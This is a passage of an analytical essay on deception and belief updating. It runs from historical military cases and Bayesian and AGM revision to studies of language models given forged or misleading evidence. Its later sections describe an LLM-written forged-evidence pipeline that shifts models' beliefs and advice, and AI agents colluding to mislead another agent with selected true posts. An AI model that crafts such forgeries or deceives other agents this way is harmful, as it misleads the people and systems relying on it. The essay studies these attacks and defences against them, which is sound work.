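Of the 68 cases, 57 involved deception, and the 91% figure counts 52 of those as successes. In 50 of the 52, the deceiver achieved surprise. In the other two, Whaley judged that the deception worked although surprise did not apply. Success here therefore mostly means that the attack surprised its victim, a lower standard than Daniel and Herbig's test of whether the deceiver benefited.

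A more serious problem is how Whaley found the cases. Only six were already labelled as deception when he came across them. Partway through the research, he made it a rule to look closely for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise. This was a good way to find forgotten deceptions that had worked, but much less likely to find those that had failed, since they might have surprised nobody. Whaley also finished before Britain and the United States began opening their secret files on wartime deception. His cases don't include Operation Cockade, the fake invasion of 1943 that the Germans ignored. If Whaley had missed 20 failures, the true rate would be 52 of 77, or 68%.

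The US Army manual describes several failures. Soviet forces on the Eastern Front tried to deceive the Germans with false radio traffic about once every two weeks, generally without success, because nothing else supported the story. These operations were smaller than the ones on Whaley's list, but they suggest that failure was common. In 1942 a German unit used fake radio messages to make a weakly held part of the front look strong, but the Russians attacked it anyway with a superior force.

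Historians can disagree about whether a deception succeeded. Whaley counts Germany's long pretence that it still planned to invade Britain as a success, and says the British believed it for more than a year after Hitler had cancelled the invasion. The US Army manual lists part of that pretence, the fake preparations of spring 1941, as a failure. It says they were unconvincing because the Germans had only five landing barges and ten fishing boats to carry the supposed invaders. Reclassifying this case would reduce Whaley's success rate only from 91% to 89%, but if historians disagree about such a well-documented case, they may disagree about others.

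The finding about warnings has a similar weakness. Heuer discusses a study by Abraham Ben-Zvi of five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor and Barbarossa. In each, analysts discounted specific signs of an attack because the signs conflicted with long-held assumptions. Ben-Zvi recommended giving such signs more weight. Heuer replies that Ben-Zvi left out the cases where analysts had been right to dismiss alarming signs as manoeuvres or bluff. Warnings before every surprise attack would mean little if similar warnings were also common when no attack followed, and Whaley's figures do not show how often that happened.

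Hesketh warned against giving deception too much credit, citing Aesop's fly, which sat on a chariot's axle and took credit for the dust raised by the wheels. The Allies may have made this mistake with their feigned threat to Norway before the Normandy landings. They learned from decoded German messages that German troops were staying in Norway, and took this as proof that the threat was working. Daniel and Herbig also give the threat some of the credit. According to the US Army manual, however, Hitler kept the troops there because he thought Norway vital, regardless of the threat. If so, the deceivers themselves accepted a convenient explanation of ambiguous evidence.

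### Ten leaked war plans

Whaley also found ten cases in which detailed military plans reached the enemy before an attack. Five were fakes planted by the attacker, and five were genuine leaks. Heuer reports that the recipients believed all five fakes and rejected four of the five genuine plans, so they judged only one of the ten correctly. Someone tossing a coin would do this badly only about once in 90 attempts.

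Daniel and Herbig suggest that the recipients found the genuine plans too good to be true, while the deceivers had taken care to make the loss of the fakes look natural, which nobody does for a real accident. The US Army manual gives an example of each. Early in the Second World War, a German aircraft carrying secret plans to attack Belgium and the Netherlands made a forced landing in Belgium. The officers tried to burn the plans and failed. The Belgian authorities decided the papers must be a trick, because they didn't think the Germans could be so careless. In North Africa, the British printed a false map of the ground near Alam el Halfa and left it in an armoured car for the Germans to capture. The Germans believed it and advanced over ground that was much harder to cross than the map showed. They had captured the map themselves, and according to the manual, successful deceptions often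 make the target work for the evidence.

Ten cases are too few to support a general rule, and the way Whaley chose them may have exaggerated the result. If a defender believes a genuine leaked plan and prepares, there is no surprise and perhaps no attack, so the case is less likely to appear in a collection built around surprise and deception. The fakes are harder to dismiss, because all five fooled enemies who had good reason to suspect a lucky find.

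### Whether alertness helps

Heuer accepts that telling people to watch for deception can help those who have never considered it, because they may notice something they had overlooked. Otherwise, he thinks it may do harm. An alert analyst becomes more sceptical of all the evidence and so relies more on existing beliefs. The reports the analyst dismisses as fake will almost certainly be the ones that do not fit those beliefs. If a deceiver has been reinforcing a false belief, those are the true reports. Alertness can also lead people to see deception where there is none.

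Stalin's case fits this argument. He was very suspicious, but he distrusted the warnings rather than the German cover story. Whaley found that even skilled deceivers such as the British fell for their enemies' cruder tricks, and he considers calls for "constant alertness" useless unless they come with a method.

Daniel and Herbig take a more favourable view of vigilance, based on work by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann. A relaxed person with no important decision to make has little reason to question existing beliefs. A person under severe time pressure looks for support for those beliefs and avoids whatever contradicts them. The vigilant person is between these two, facing an important decision but expecting to have time to make it, and actively seeks contrary information to learn what a mistake might cost. Daniel and Herbig therefore advise deceivers that if the target must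 change its mind, the best time to approach it is when it is moderately worried.

The two accounts make different predictions, and which attitude serves the target better depends on whether its starting belief is true:

| Target's starting belief | Target suspicious of its sources | Target vigilant about its decision |
|---|---|---|
| False, and the deceiver reinforces it | Dismisses true warnings and stays wrong | Considers true warnings and may correct itself |
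| True, and the deceiver attacks it | Dismisses forged evidence and stays right | Considers forged evidence and may be misled |

Most recorded deceptions reinforced what the target already believed, so the situation in the top row is probably more common, and vigilance does better there. But someone can hold both attitudes at once, distrusting their sources and also wanting to hear the other side. To separate the effects, an experimenter would have to vary the warning about deception independently of the time allowed, and give some people a true starting belief and others a false one. Neither Heuer nor Daniel and Herbig report such an experiment.

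Heuer recommends listing every plausible hypothesis, including deception, and asking which evidence would help tell them apart. People usually ask only whether a report is consistent with what they believe, and a good cover story ensures that it is. Troops massing on the Soviet border were consistent with both an exercise and an invasion, so their presence did not show which was planned. A Soviet analyst needed to ask what an invasion would require that an exercise would not, and whether anyone had seen it.

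## How beliefs should change when a source may be hostile

Heuer's advice to ask which evidence would tell an invasion from an exercise can be turned into arithmetic with Bayes' rule. The rule works with the odds of a hypothesis, which are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. When evidence arrives, the odds change like this:

new odds = old odds × *P*(evidence | hypothesis true) / *P*(evidence | hypothesis false)

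*P*(evidence | hypothesis true) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. If the evidence is twice as probable when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, seeing it doubles the odds that the hypothesis is true. Evidence that is equally probable either way leaves those odds unchanged, even if it looks striking.

### One report from a source that may be lying

Suppose a German commander in 1944 thinks the Allies are equally likely to land at Calais or Normandy, so the odds for Calais are 1. A spy in England then reports "Calais". An honest spy names the right site 90% of the time, and a spy under Allied control always says "Calais". The commander sets the source reliability *r*, the probability that the spy is honest rather than under Allied control, at 0.8.

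If the landing will be at Calais, the probability of this report is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.92. If it will be at Normandy, the probability is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.28. The report therefore multiplies the odds of Calais by 0.92/0.28, about 3.3, and raises the commander's belief in Calais from 0.5 to 0.77. If the commander had trusted the spy completely, the report would have multiplied the odds by 9 and raised the belief to 0.90.

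A report of "Normandy" from the same spy would count for more. A controlled spy never says that, so the report can only come from an honest one, and it multiplies the odds for Normandy by the full 9. This reasoning works only if the commander knows which lie the enemy wants to tell. The recipients who rejected four out of five genuine leaked war plans had guessed wrong about the enemy's intended lie.

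*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) derives a similar rule from axioms. An agent that no longer fully trusts the stated description of its source, but keeps the other Bayesian axioms, takes a weighted average of two ordinary Bayesian beliefs, one that assumes the description is true and one that assumes it is false. Each belief gets more weight the better its assumption predicted the report. In the Calais example, the commander's belief would be 0.9 if the spy were honest and 0.5 if the spy were controlled, because a controlled spy's report carries no information. With weights of two thirds and one third, the average is again 0.77.

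The report also changes what the commander thinks of the spy. By the same weights, the probability that the spy is controlled has risen from 0.2 to 0.33, because a controlled spy was certain to say "Calais" and an honest one was not. The effect is larger when the report is surprising. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) gives the example of someone who says that the Earth is flat. The listener should find a flat Earth very slightly more likely and the speaker less reliable. If the commander had given Calais a probability of only 0.1, the report would raise it to 0.27 and the probability that the spy is controlled to 0.58. As with Heuer's alert analysts, this added suspicion helps when the starting belief is true and does harm when it is false.

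### Five reports that one person may have written

Now suppose five spies all report "Calais". If each spy's chance of being under enemy control is independent of the others', each report multiplies the odds of Calais by 3.3. Together, the five reports multiply the odds by about 380, which raises the belief in Calais to 0.997.

But the Allies controlled the whole German spy network in Britain, so the commander should consider that either all five spies are honest or one controller runs them all. If they are honest, the probability that all five say "Calais" is 0.9⁵ when that is true and 0.1⁵ when it is false. If one controller runs them, they all say it either way. The five reports together then multiply the odds by

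(0.8 × 0.9⁵ + 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.1⁵ + 0.2) ≈ 3.4

The belief is 0.77, the same as after one report. The difference between 0.77 and 0.997 comes entirely from the assumption about who might control the spies.

| Reports of "Calais" | Odds multiplied by, one possible controller | Belief in Calais | Probability of enemy control | Belief if treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
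| 2 | 4.1 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.997 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | more than 0.999 |

After the second report, further agreement lowers the belief. Honest spies make mistakes one time in ten, so 20 of them would all name the right site only about 12% of the time. Controlled spies would always agree. Perfect agreement therefore becomes evidence of a controller. (This assumes that honest spies make their mistakes separately. If they all relied on the same newspaper, they could agree without anyone controlling them.)

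If a controller would be certain to send "Calais", a unanimous "Calais" can multiply the odds by at most 1/(1 − *r*), which is 5 here, however many spies report and however accurate the honest ones are. That would raise the belief to 0.83. More agreement among the same spies cannot raise it beyond that, but a report from a channel that the enemy could not have captured along with them can. One report of "Calais" from a separate source of the same quality would raise the belief from 0.77 to 0.92. Similarly, an agent that finds five review sites praising the same heater may learn more from a single report on the laboratory's own site than from a sixth review.

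Philosophers of science have studied the same problem with faulty instruments in place of spies. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* treats sources as independent when each one responds only to the fact it reports on. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) modelled an unreliable source as one that answers at random. Repeating a measurement on the same instrument then helps, because a random instrument would probably give conflicting readings eventually. They found that two readings from one instrument can support a hypothesis more than readings from two separate instruments.

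Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources in science are more often biased than random. A biased instrument gives the same wrong answer every time, so a second reading from it adds nothing. For example, suppose a hypothesis has even odds and an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case it is always right. If it is unreliable, it has a 20% chance of giving a positive reading. One positive reading raises the belief to 0.69. A second from the same instrument raises it to 0.88 if unreliable instruments answer at random, but leaves it at 0.69 if they are biased. A second positive reading from a separate instrument raises it to 0.84 in both cases.

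A deceiver wants the reports to agree, so it is much more like Claveau's biased instrument than like a random one. Claveau also found that more independence does not always mean more support, but the exceptions occur only when the probability that a source is reliable is below 0.18. In some of them, a second agreeing report lowers the belief, just as each agreeing report from the third on lowers the commander's belief.

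### Explained anomalies and planted contradictions

A cover story raises the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a Soviet analyst in 1941 thinks a German invasion is 10% likely. Troops on the border are certain if an invasion is coming and 5% likely otherwise, so seeing them multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the analyst's belief to 69%. If the analyst accepts that Germany is training there for an invasion of Britain, the troops become, say, 80% likely even without a planned attack on the Soviet Union. Seeing them then multiplies the odds by only 1.25 and raises the belief from 10% to 12%.

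A careful analyst would not let the story change their beliefs this much. Germany would tell the same story whether or not it was true, so hearing it should not make such an exercise seem more likely. If a huge exercise on the border was only 5% likely before Germany mentioned it, the troops should still count as evidence of an invasion by a factor of 20. The story misleads a target who forgets who is telling it or who already found the explanation plausible. In 1941 the explanation was already at least somewhat plausible, because Germany was at war with Britain and had prepared to invade it.

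Several explained anomalies can still add up. Ten independent observations that each multiply the odds by 1.25 together multiply them by 9.3, enough to raise the analyst's probability from 0.10 to 0.51. Someone who dismisses each one as trivial misses their combined effect, which is Heuer's point about contrary evidence that arrives in small pieces. However, if a single exercise would account for all ten, they are no more independent than five spies with one controller, and together they may count for little more than one.

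Planted contradictions work differently, by cancelling real evidence, and they only need to be as convincing as the evidence they cancel. Suppose one heater in ten fails its tip-over test, and a laboratory's report on a particular heater multiplies the odds of failure by 20. The agent's belief that the heater is dangerous rises from 0.1 to 0.69. If the agent then reads a forged report that seems equally trustworthy and divides the odds by 20, its belief returns to 0.1.

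The outcome depends on the prior. An agent that returns to thinking the heater is 90% likely to be safe will probably buy it, so here the seller gains from confusion alone. If most heaters failed the test, the same two reports would leave the agent wary. A forgery that deserves less trust also does less harm. If it only halves the odds, the belief stays at 0.53.

A deceiver who cannot forge a credible report can try to lower *r* instead. In the Calais example, one report multiplies the odds by 3.3 when *r* is 0.8, by 1.7 when it is 0.5 and by 1.2 when it is 0.2. Persuading the commander that most spies are probably controlled would therefore make their reports nearly worthless, even if no one sent a false one.

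### Belief revision without probabilities

Logicians have a separate theory of how beliefs should change, in which an agent either accepts a statement or does not. The dominant version is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives the standard account. The agent's beliefs form a set *K*, which contains everything that follows logically from its members. *K* + *p* means *K* with the statement *p* added and nothing removed. *K* ∗ *p* means *K* revised by *p*. The revision first removes any belief that *p* is false, along with enough other beliefs that it no longer follows, and then adds *p*. When the agent must choose what to give up, it should give up its less "entrenched" beliefs, those that explain less and matter less to its other reasoning.

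Six basic postulates govern revision:

| Postulate | Formal statement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *K* ∗ *p* contains all its logical consequences | The agent accepts whatever follows from its beliefs |
| Success | *p* is in *K* ∗ *p* | The agent always accepts the new information |
| Inclusion | *K* ∗ *p* is part of *K* + *p* | It adds nothing that does not follow from *p* and its old beliefs |
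| Vacuity | If not-*p* is not in *K*, then *K* ∗ *p* = *K* + *p* | If *p* contradicts nothing, it removes nothing |
| Consistency | *K* ∗ *p* is consistent if *p* is | It does not end up contradicting itself |
| Extensionality | If *p* and *q* are logically equivalent, *K* ∗ *p* = *K* ∗ *q* | The wording makes no difference |

Success is the most controversial of these even when nobody is lying, since some statements are too implausible to accept from anyone. It is plainly a bad rule when the source is hostile. If the agent treats "the heater passed its tip-over test" as new information, Success requires it to believe the review site, and Consistency requires it to give up what the laboratory found. The agent therefore ends up believing whichever source it heard from last.

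Rules for repeated revision can make this worse. Under one of the four extra postulates that Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed in 1997, if *q* contradicts *p*, revising by *p* and then by *q* should give the same beliefs as revising by *q* alone. An agent that reads the laboratory's report and then the forgery therefore ends up with the same beliefs as if it had read only the forgery. Under Bayes' rule, both reports continue to count, and their order makes no difference.

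One way to keep Success is to treat the input as a fact about what the source says. The agent can safely accept "this site states that the heater passed", because it can read the statement on the page. Whether it should also believe that the heater passed depends on how far it trusts the site. The agent therefore has to keep each claim together with its source, and summaries and notes tend to lose that link.

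Another way is to let the agent refuse. Logicians have worked out several methods, which they group under the name "non-prioritised" belief change:

- In semi-revision, the agent accepts a contradictory statement only if it has more "epistemic value" than the beliefs it would displace.
- In screened revision, which Makinson proposed in 1997, some core beliefs are immune, and the agent rejects any input that conflicts with them.
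- In credibility-limited revision, there is a set of credible statements. The agent revises normally by anything in the set and ignores everything else.
- In selective revision, the agent can accept part of an input. It could take the heater's price and weight from the review site and leave out the tip-over test.

All of these methods would let an agent reject the forged test, but none determines whether it should. Screened revision protects core beliefs whether they are true or false. If "Germany will issue an ultimatum first" had been one of Stalin's core beliefs, the method would have required him to reject the warnings. The basic form of credibility-limited revision assigns credibility to statements, not sources, so it treats "the heater passed" the same whether the laboratory or the seller says it. Rejecting a statement also leaves the agent's state unchanged, so the agent rejects a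 tenth warning just as it did the first. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez addressed this last problem in 2008 with an operation that makes a rejected statement more plausible without yet making it a belief, so that the agent accepts it more easily later.

The theory is more helpful once a source turns out to be false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later the reader learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. The reader should believe this without believing in the son and the daughter again, but an AGM postulate called Recovery requires the reader to take back both beliefs. Models that use a "belief base" avoid this mistake. They separate the beliefs an agent holds in their own right from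 those it derives, so a derived belief disappears when the agent gives up the beliefs that supported it. Likewise, an agent that discovers the review site is fake should drop "safe for a child's bedroom" if that conclusion rested only on the invented test.

### Reasoning about an opponent through explanations

The philosopher Paul Thagard developed a method that looks for the set of beliefs that best explain one another. His *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* describes ECHO, a program that carries out this method. Each statement is a node in a network. ECHO links two statements positively if one helps to explain the other, and negatively if they contradict each other or offer rival explanations. Observations get some support of their own. ECHO then passes activation along the links repeatedly until the values settle, and accepts the statements whose final values are positive.

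In 1992 Thagard applied explanatory coherence to reasoning about adversaries. Generals, companies and game players all need a model of their opponent that includes the opponent's model of them. Thagard thought explanatory coherence captured part of this reasoning, particularly where there is deception.

In the Calais example, ECHO might compare two explanations of the spies' reports. One is that the landing will be at Calais, and the other is that it will be at Normandy and the Allies control the spies. ECHO weakens the links when an explanation needs several assumptions together, so the deception explanation starts at a disadvantage. If photographs then show landing craft gathering far to the west of Calais, the Normandy hypothesis explains them, gains activation, and passes some of it to the assumption that the Allies control the spies. The commander can also add a node for the opponent's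 model of the commander, "the Allies know that we expect Calais", which explains why they would choose that lie.

ECHO needs only a list of what explains what, whereas a probabilistic network needs numbers for every link, so ECHO is convenient when nobody could defend those numbers. But an activation value is not a probability, so a commander cannot use it to work out how many divisions to keep at Normandy. ECHO also evaluates only the hypotheses it is given, so if nobody enters the possibility that the Allies control the spies, the network will settle on Calais.

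### A hypothesis that can explain anything

Deception is a troublesome hypothesis because it can explain nearly everything. Someone who suspects it can take agreement between reports as a sign that the enemy coordinated them, and disagreement as a sign that the enemy is sowing confusion. Stalin dismissed warnings of the 1941 German invasion in much this way.

*Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, discusses a case that shows why this reasoning is sometimes correct. In 37,100 trials, a woman reportedly guessed 9,410 cards correctly, with a one in five chance of being right each time. Luck would give about 7,420 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 77, so her score was almost 26 standard deviations above what luck predicts. Jaynes ruled out luck but still did not believe in her telepathy, because fraud or error would explain the same result and was more likely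 to begin with. If the prior probability of fraud is one in a thousand and that of telepathy is one in a million, and both predict the result equally well, fraud remains a thousand times more likely than telepathy afterwards, and a higher score would only make fraud more certain.

Experimenters could have changed Jaynes's mind by ruling out the ways of cheating one at a time. Someone who says every report is "just what they want us to think" has no such test in mind. In effect, that person assigns a probability of 1 to a deceiver saying "Calais" and also to the same deceiver saying "Normandy", although the probabilities of two mutually exclusive reports can't add up to more than 1.

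An agent therefore has to specify what a deception hypothesis predicts before the evidence arrives. The commander assumed that controlled spies would always say "Calais", so five such reports raised the probability of enemy control from 0.2 to 0.46. Suppose the commander had assumed only that a controller might have them say anything, with each spy equally likely to name either site. The probability of all five saying "Calais" under enemy control would then have been 1 in 32, and the same reports would have reduced the probability of control to 0.03, even though the vaguer hypothesis was compatible with any reports.

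A definite prediction about what a hostile source will say can also be too narrow. If four spies say "Calais" and one says "Normandy", a commander who thinks that controlled spies always say "Calais" must conclude that these spies are honest. The reports then multiply the odds for Calais by 729, and the belief becomes 0.999. A controller who knows how the commander reasons will arrange one dissenting report to make the spies look honest. If the commander allows a 50% chance that a controller would plant one dissenter, the same reports multiply the odds by only 3.6. The likelihoods have to describe what an intelligent opponent would do, and an opponent who learns them can change tactics.

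The prior probability that a source is hostile also needs a basis. A shopping agent could base it on how often month-old review sites turn out to belong to sellers, or on who can write to a given channel. The hypothesis that a seller runs the site also makes predictions the agent can check, such as links to a single shop or wording that matches the seller's advertisements.

Misjudging a source's reliability, *r*, can be worse than ignoring it. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tests Nous, a memory system that updates stored beliefs by Bayes' rule, using a reliability for each claim. When reliability varied and Nous had the right values, it scored 100, against 74.3 for a memory that keeps only the latest claim and 48.2 for one that keeps the most frequent. With the same reliability for every claim, Nous scored 67.1 and the latest-claim memory 73.5. In a separate test, Nous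 estimated reliability from the statements themselves. The test included cases where the true statement was hedged and the false one confident, and Nous got none of these right. The latest-claim memory scored 42, the most-frequent memory 50, and a language model that read all the statements in order 17. Anyone can write confidently, so a forger can control *r* when an agent judges reliability by tone.

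### How far language models follow these rules

Researchers have tested language models against the logical and probabilistic rules, but those tests did not involve hostile sources in the sense used here. In the studies below, the test designers decide what counts as evidence. Other experiments give models fabricated documents and forged search results.

*AGM-Bench* tests the logical rules on 2,400 artificial scenarios in which seven models had to revise a set of beliefs when given new and sometimes contradictory information. The models nearly always accepted the new information (Success) and avoided contradicting themselves (Consistency). But they systematically violated Inclusion, which the benchmark treats as a test of minimal change, and they changed unrelated beliefs. Over several revisions, they kept information that the scenario had withdrawn and dropped beliefs that the new evidence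 did not affect.

The seven models include o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which OpenAI and DeepSeek trained to reason at length and released in January 2025. These two did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision but got worse faster over a series of revisions. Both are nearly two years old, and newer models may do better. The rule that the seven models followed best is the one a forger would want them to follow, and keeping withdrawn information means that a forged claim could still influence an agent after someone exposes it.

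Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, tested the probabilistic rule on two-player poker. Poker suits this test because an opponent's bets are evidence about their hidden cards, but the opponent may be bluffing. They asked Llama-3.1-70B what it believed about the opponent's hand and compared its 1,084 answers with two calculated beliefs, one based only on which cards remained and the other also on the opponent's actions.

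The model's answers were only slightly closer to the calculation that ignored the opponent's actions, by 0.014 on a distance measure that runs from 0 to 1. Two other results are more informative. The model badly underestimated how common weak "trash" hands are, giving them a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. The size of its updates also had almost nothing to do with the strength of the evidence, with a correlation of about 0.06, and the updates were three to six times too large. An agent like this changes its beliefs about as much for a worthless report as for a decisive one. If it treats each of five copied reviews as new evidence, repetition alone will persuade it. However, this is one model, now more than two years old, and Ilanyan and Jain measured its stated beliefs, which may differ from the ones it would bet on.

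An agent also has to recognise when not to update. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) gave about 30 language models a series of premises, some of which should have overturned an earlier conclusion. The models were generally poor at revising their conclusions appropriately, and those that did well when a change was needed often did worse when it wasn't. Training a model to be more open to correction may therefore make it easier to talk out of a true belief.

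*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) separates these abilities with a benchmark called BeliefTrack. In one task, a hidden rule accepts or rejects sets of three numbers, and the model has a list of candidate rules. If the host reports that the hidden rule accepts 1, 2, 3, then "the sum is greater than 10" is no longer possible, but "the numbers ascend" still is. In the other task, the candidates are faults in an electrical circuit and the evidence is meter readings. After every turn, the model must list exactly the candidates that remain possible, and a program checks the answer.

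The benchmark tests for three kinds of failure. A model fails to stay if it changes its list when new evidence adds nothing to the earlier evidence. It fails to update if it gives the wrong list after the host corrects an earlier result. It fails to isolate if it answers correctly without distractions but incorrectly when the host adds remarks that contain no evidence, such as praise for a wrong hypothesis, time pressure, or a claim that the wrong hypothesis is certainly correct.

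| Model and task | Failed to stay | Failed to update | Failed to isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024), rules | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024), circuits | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026), rules | 47% | 60% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026), circuits | 43% | 63% | 95% |

The scoring is strict, because Xu and colleagues ran each case three times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong. If the runs were independent, a 47% failure rate would mean that about 19% of single runs failed, and a 95% rate that about 64% did. The newer model's isolation figures also rest on only 43 cases per task. Both models are small. In a pilot, Xu and colleagues gave larger models 135 rule problems with distracting remarks. The error rates were 46.7% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 31.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 20.0% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and OpenAI has since released much stronger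 models.

Confident assertions did the most damage of the three kinds of distraction. One template says there is "no serious doubt" about the wrong hypothesis. The models also did worse when more turns separated a mistaken result from its correction, and when more redundant evidence had accumulated. This suggests that long investigations are more likely than short ones to distort an agent's beliefs, even when no opponent is prolonging them.

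Telling the models how to keep track of evidence helped the older model on some measures and hardly helped the newer one. With these instructions, Qwen3.5-9B's failures to update on the rules task rose from 60% to 69%. Training was much more effective, reducing failure rates by 70.9% on average when Xu and colleagues rewarded the models for each answer according to how much their list overlapped with the correct one. Training on the rules task also improved results on the circuits task. Although the training included no distracting remarks, Qwen3.5-9B's failures to isolate on the rules task fell from 84% to 19%. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

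Xu and colleagues also asked the models to rank the candidates. An untrained model sometimes ranked a correct candidate first but left it off its list, so a wrong answer did not always mean that the model had lost track of the evidence. The researchers then averaged the difference between the trained and untrained models' internal activity and added it to the untrained model. This reduced its failures on the rules task by 49% to 92%, but they had chosen the settings using the same examples on which they measured the result. The circuits task is a fairer test because they kept those settings unchanged, and failures there fell by 13% to 24%.

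In BeliefTrack the meter readings are genuine, the host's corrections are always true, and the instructions tell the model which remarks count as evidence. A model can therefore score perfectly by trusting the host's evidence completely (*r* = 1) and ignoring everything else (*r* = 0). Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations mix evidence with other material, and that a model trained to filter too much might ignore legitimate feedback. An agent shopping for a heater isn't told which corrections are real. If the seller posts a fake notice that the laboratory has withdrawn its report, a model with a perfect BeliefTrack score could still discard the laboratory's finding, as it would after a genuine correction.

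## Evidence built to convince AI models and evidence built to confuse them

BeliefTrack uses only genuine evidence, but other experimenters have given language models evidence they forged or selected to mislead, and measured how much the models' answers changed. Most of them tried to make a model accept one particular falsehood (misleading deception), and very few tried to leave it unsure.

### Forged evidence that is hard to disprove

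Models that reject a false claim on its own often accept it when it comes with well-made supporting evidence. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test called MisBelief to measure this. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 turn real news articles on eight subjects, including health, technology and sports, into 4,800 false claims. A third of the claims contradict the facts outright, a third mix accurate context with invented details, and a third stay close to the article but change its conclusion through a subtle distortion or omission.

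GPT-4.1 also wrote the evidence, playing three roles. It drafted supporting material, looked for conflicts with well-known facts, and rewrote the material to remove those conflicts while keeping the false message. The conflicts might otherwise have warned a reader. Human experts rated the finished evidence 3.79 out of 5 for credibility.

The models under test then rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). These are the average scores for the subtly distorted claims:

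| Model | No evidence | First-draft evidence | Evidence after three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

The first drafts had little effect, and GPT-5 believed the claims slightly less after reading them, so the models were not just agreeing with whatever they read. The revised evidence moved every model's score past the scale's midpoint of 3. A single revised piece of evidence raised GPT-5's score by 85%.

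Wan and colleagues report an average rise of 93% across all models and claims, but percentages exaggerate changes near the bottom of a scale that starts at 1. A rise from 1 to 2 counts as 100%, while a rise from 4 to 5 counts as only 25%. On the claims that directly contradict the facts, GPT-5's score rose by 140%, from 1.19 to 2.86, which is still on the disbelieving side of the scale.

They also conclude that larger models can be more susceptible, because Qwen2.5-72B gave the false claims higher scores than Qwen2.5-32B did. But the larger model's score was already higher before it saw the evidence, and the evidence raised it by less (1.29 points against 1.79). Their finding about reasoning is more convincing. Qwen-turbo's initial score was about the same with and without reasoning, but its final score was 0.69 points higher with reasoning. They suggest that a model trained to reason builds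 on the premises it receives and checks whether they are consistent with each other, as the premises in well-made forgeries are.

The forged evidence also changed the models' advice. On 800 questions, such as whether to get vaccinated, GPT-5 changed 29% of its recommendations after reading it, and Qwen2.5-72B changed 37.6%. GPT-5 often replaced cautious advice, such as waiting for confirmation, with riskier advice.

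Some of this change in belief is reasonable. If a careful reader sees several credible reports of a plausible event and has no other source, they should think the event more likely. Every claim in MisBelief is false, so a model that disbelieved everything would get a perfect score. The test shows that good forgeries change models' beliefs a lot, but not how much of that change was a mistake.

### Warning a model about the motive behind the evidence

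Fact-checking does little against evidence that is hard to disprove, so Wan and colleagues tried warning the model about the evidence's purpose. In their method, Deceptive Intent Shielding, a second model, the analyst, reads each piece of evidence and describes the intent it infers, such as selective citation or misleading framing. The model under test reads this description before it reads the evidence.

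How much the warnings helped depended on which model wrote them. On the subtly distorted claims, GPT-5's belief was 1.94 without any evidence and 3.91 with the forged evidence. Adding warnings lowered it to 2.81 with GPT-4.1 as the analyst, 3.37 with GPT-5 and 3.51 with Qwen2.5-72B, undoing about 56%, 27% and 20% of the forgeries' effect. GPT-4.1 had also written the forgeries, which may be why it was the best at describing them. A defender will rarely have the forger's own model as an analyst.

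The method also has to distinguish deceptive evidence from honest evidence, and there is little support for the claim that it can. Wan and colleagues tried to show that intent is recognisable by having GPT-5 classify the forged evidence as supporting its claim directly, supporting it indirectly or opposing it. GPT-5 classed about 99% as supporting. But honest evidence also supports its conclusion, as the laboratory's report on the heater does. The researchers measured the warnings' effect on belief in false claims, which doesn't show how much the same warnings would reduce belief in true ones. Heuer raised the same objection to general alertness.

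### Misleading with true statements

Researchers who study people call it paltering when someone misleads with true statements. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this to one another, using tweets about six news events, including the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris. In each trial, colluding agents used only tweets labelled true or non-rumour to try to make a victim agent accept a rumour that the original dataset labelled false or unverified.

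One colluding agent selected and drafted the material, another split it into posts and ordered them, and a third checked the posts against their sources and judged how strongly they suggested the rumour. Simulated accounts then published them. The victim, a model acting as a news analyst, read the posts and reported its conclusions. The researchers showed it the rumour only after it had reported, and asked whether the posts supported it.

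In one case, the posts said that a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, was present when the *Charlie Hebdo* attack began and that he had died. The targeted AI model inferred that he was the first person killed, although the posts didn't give the order of the deaths.

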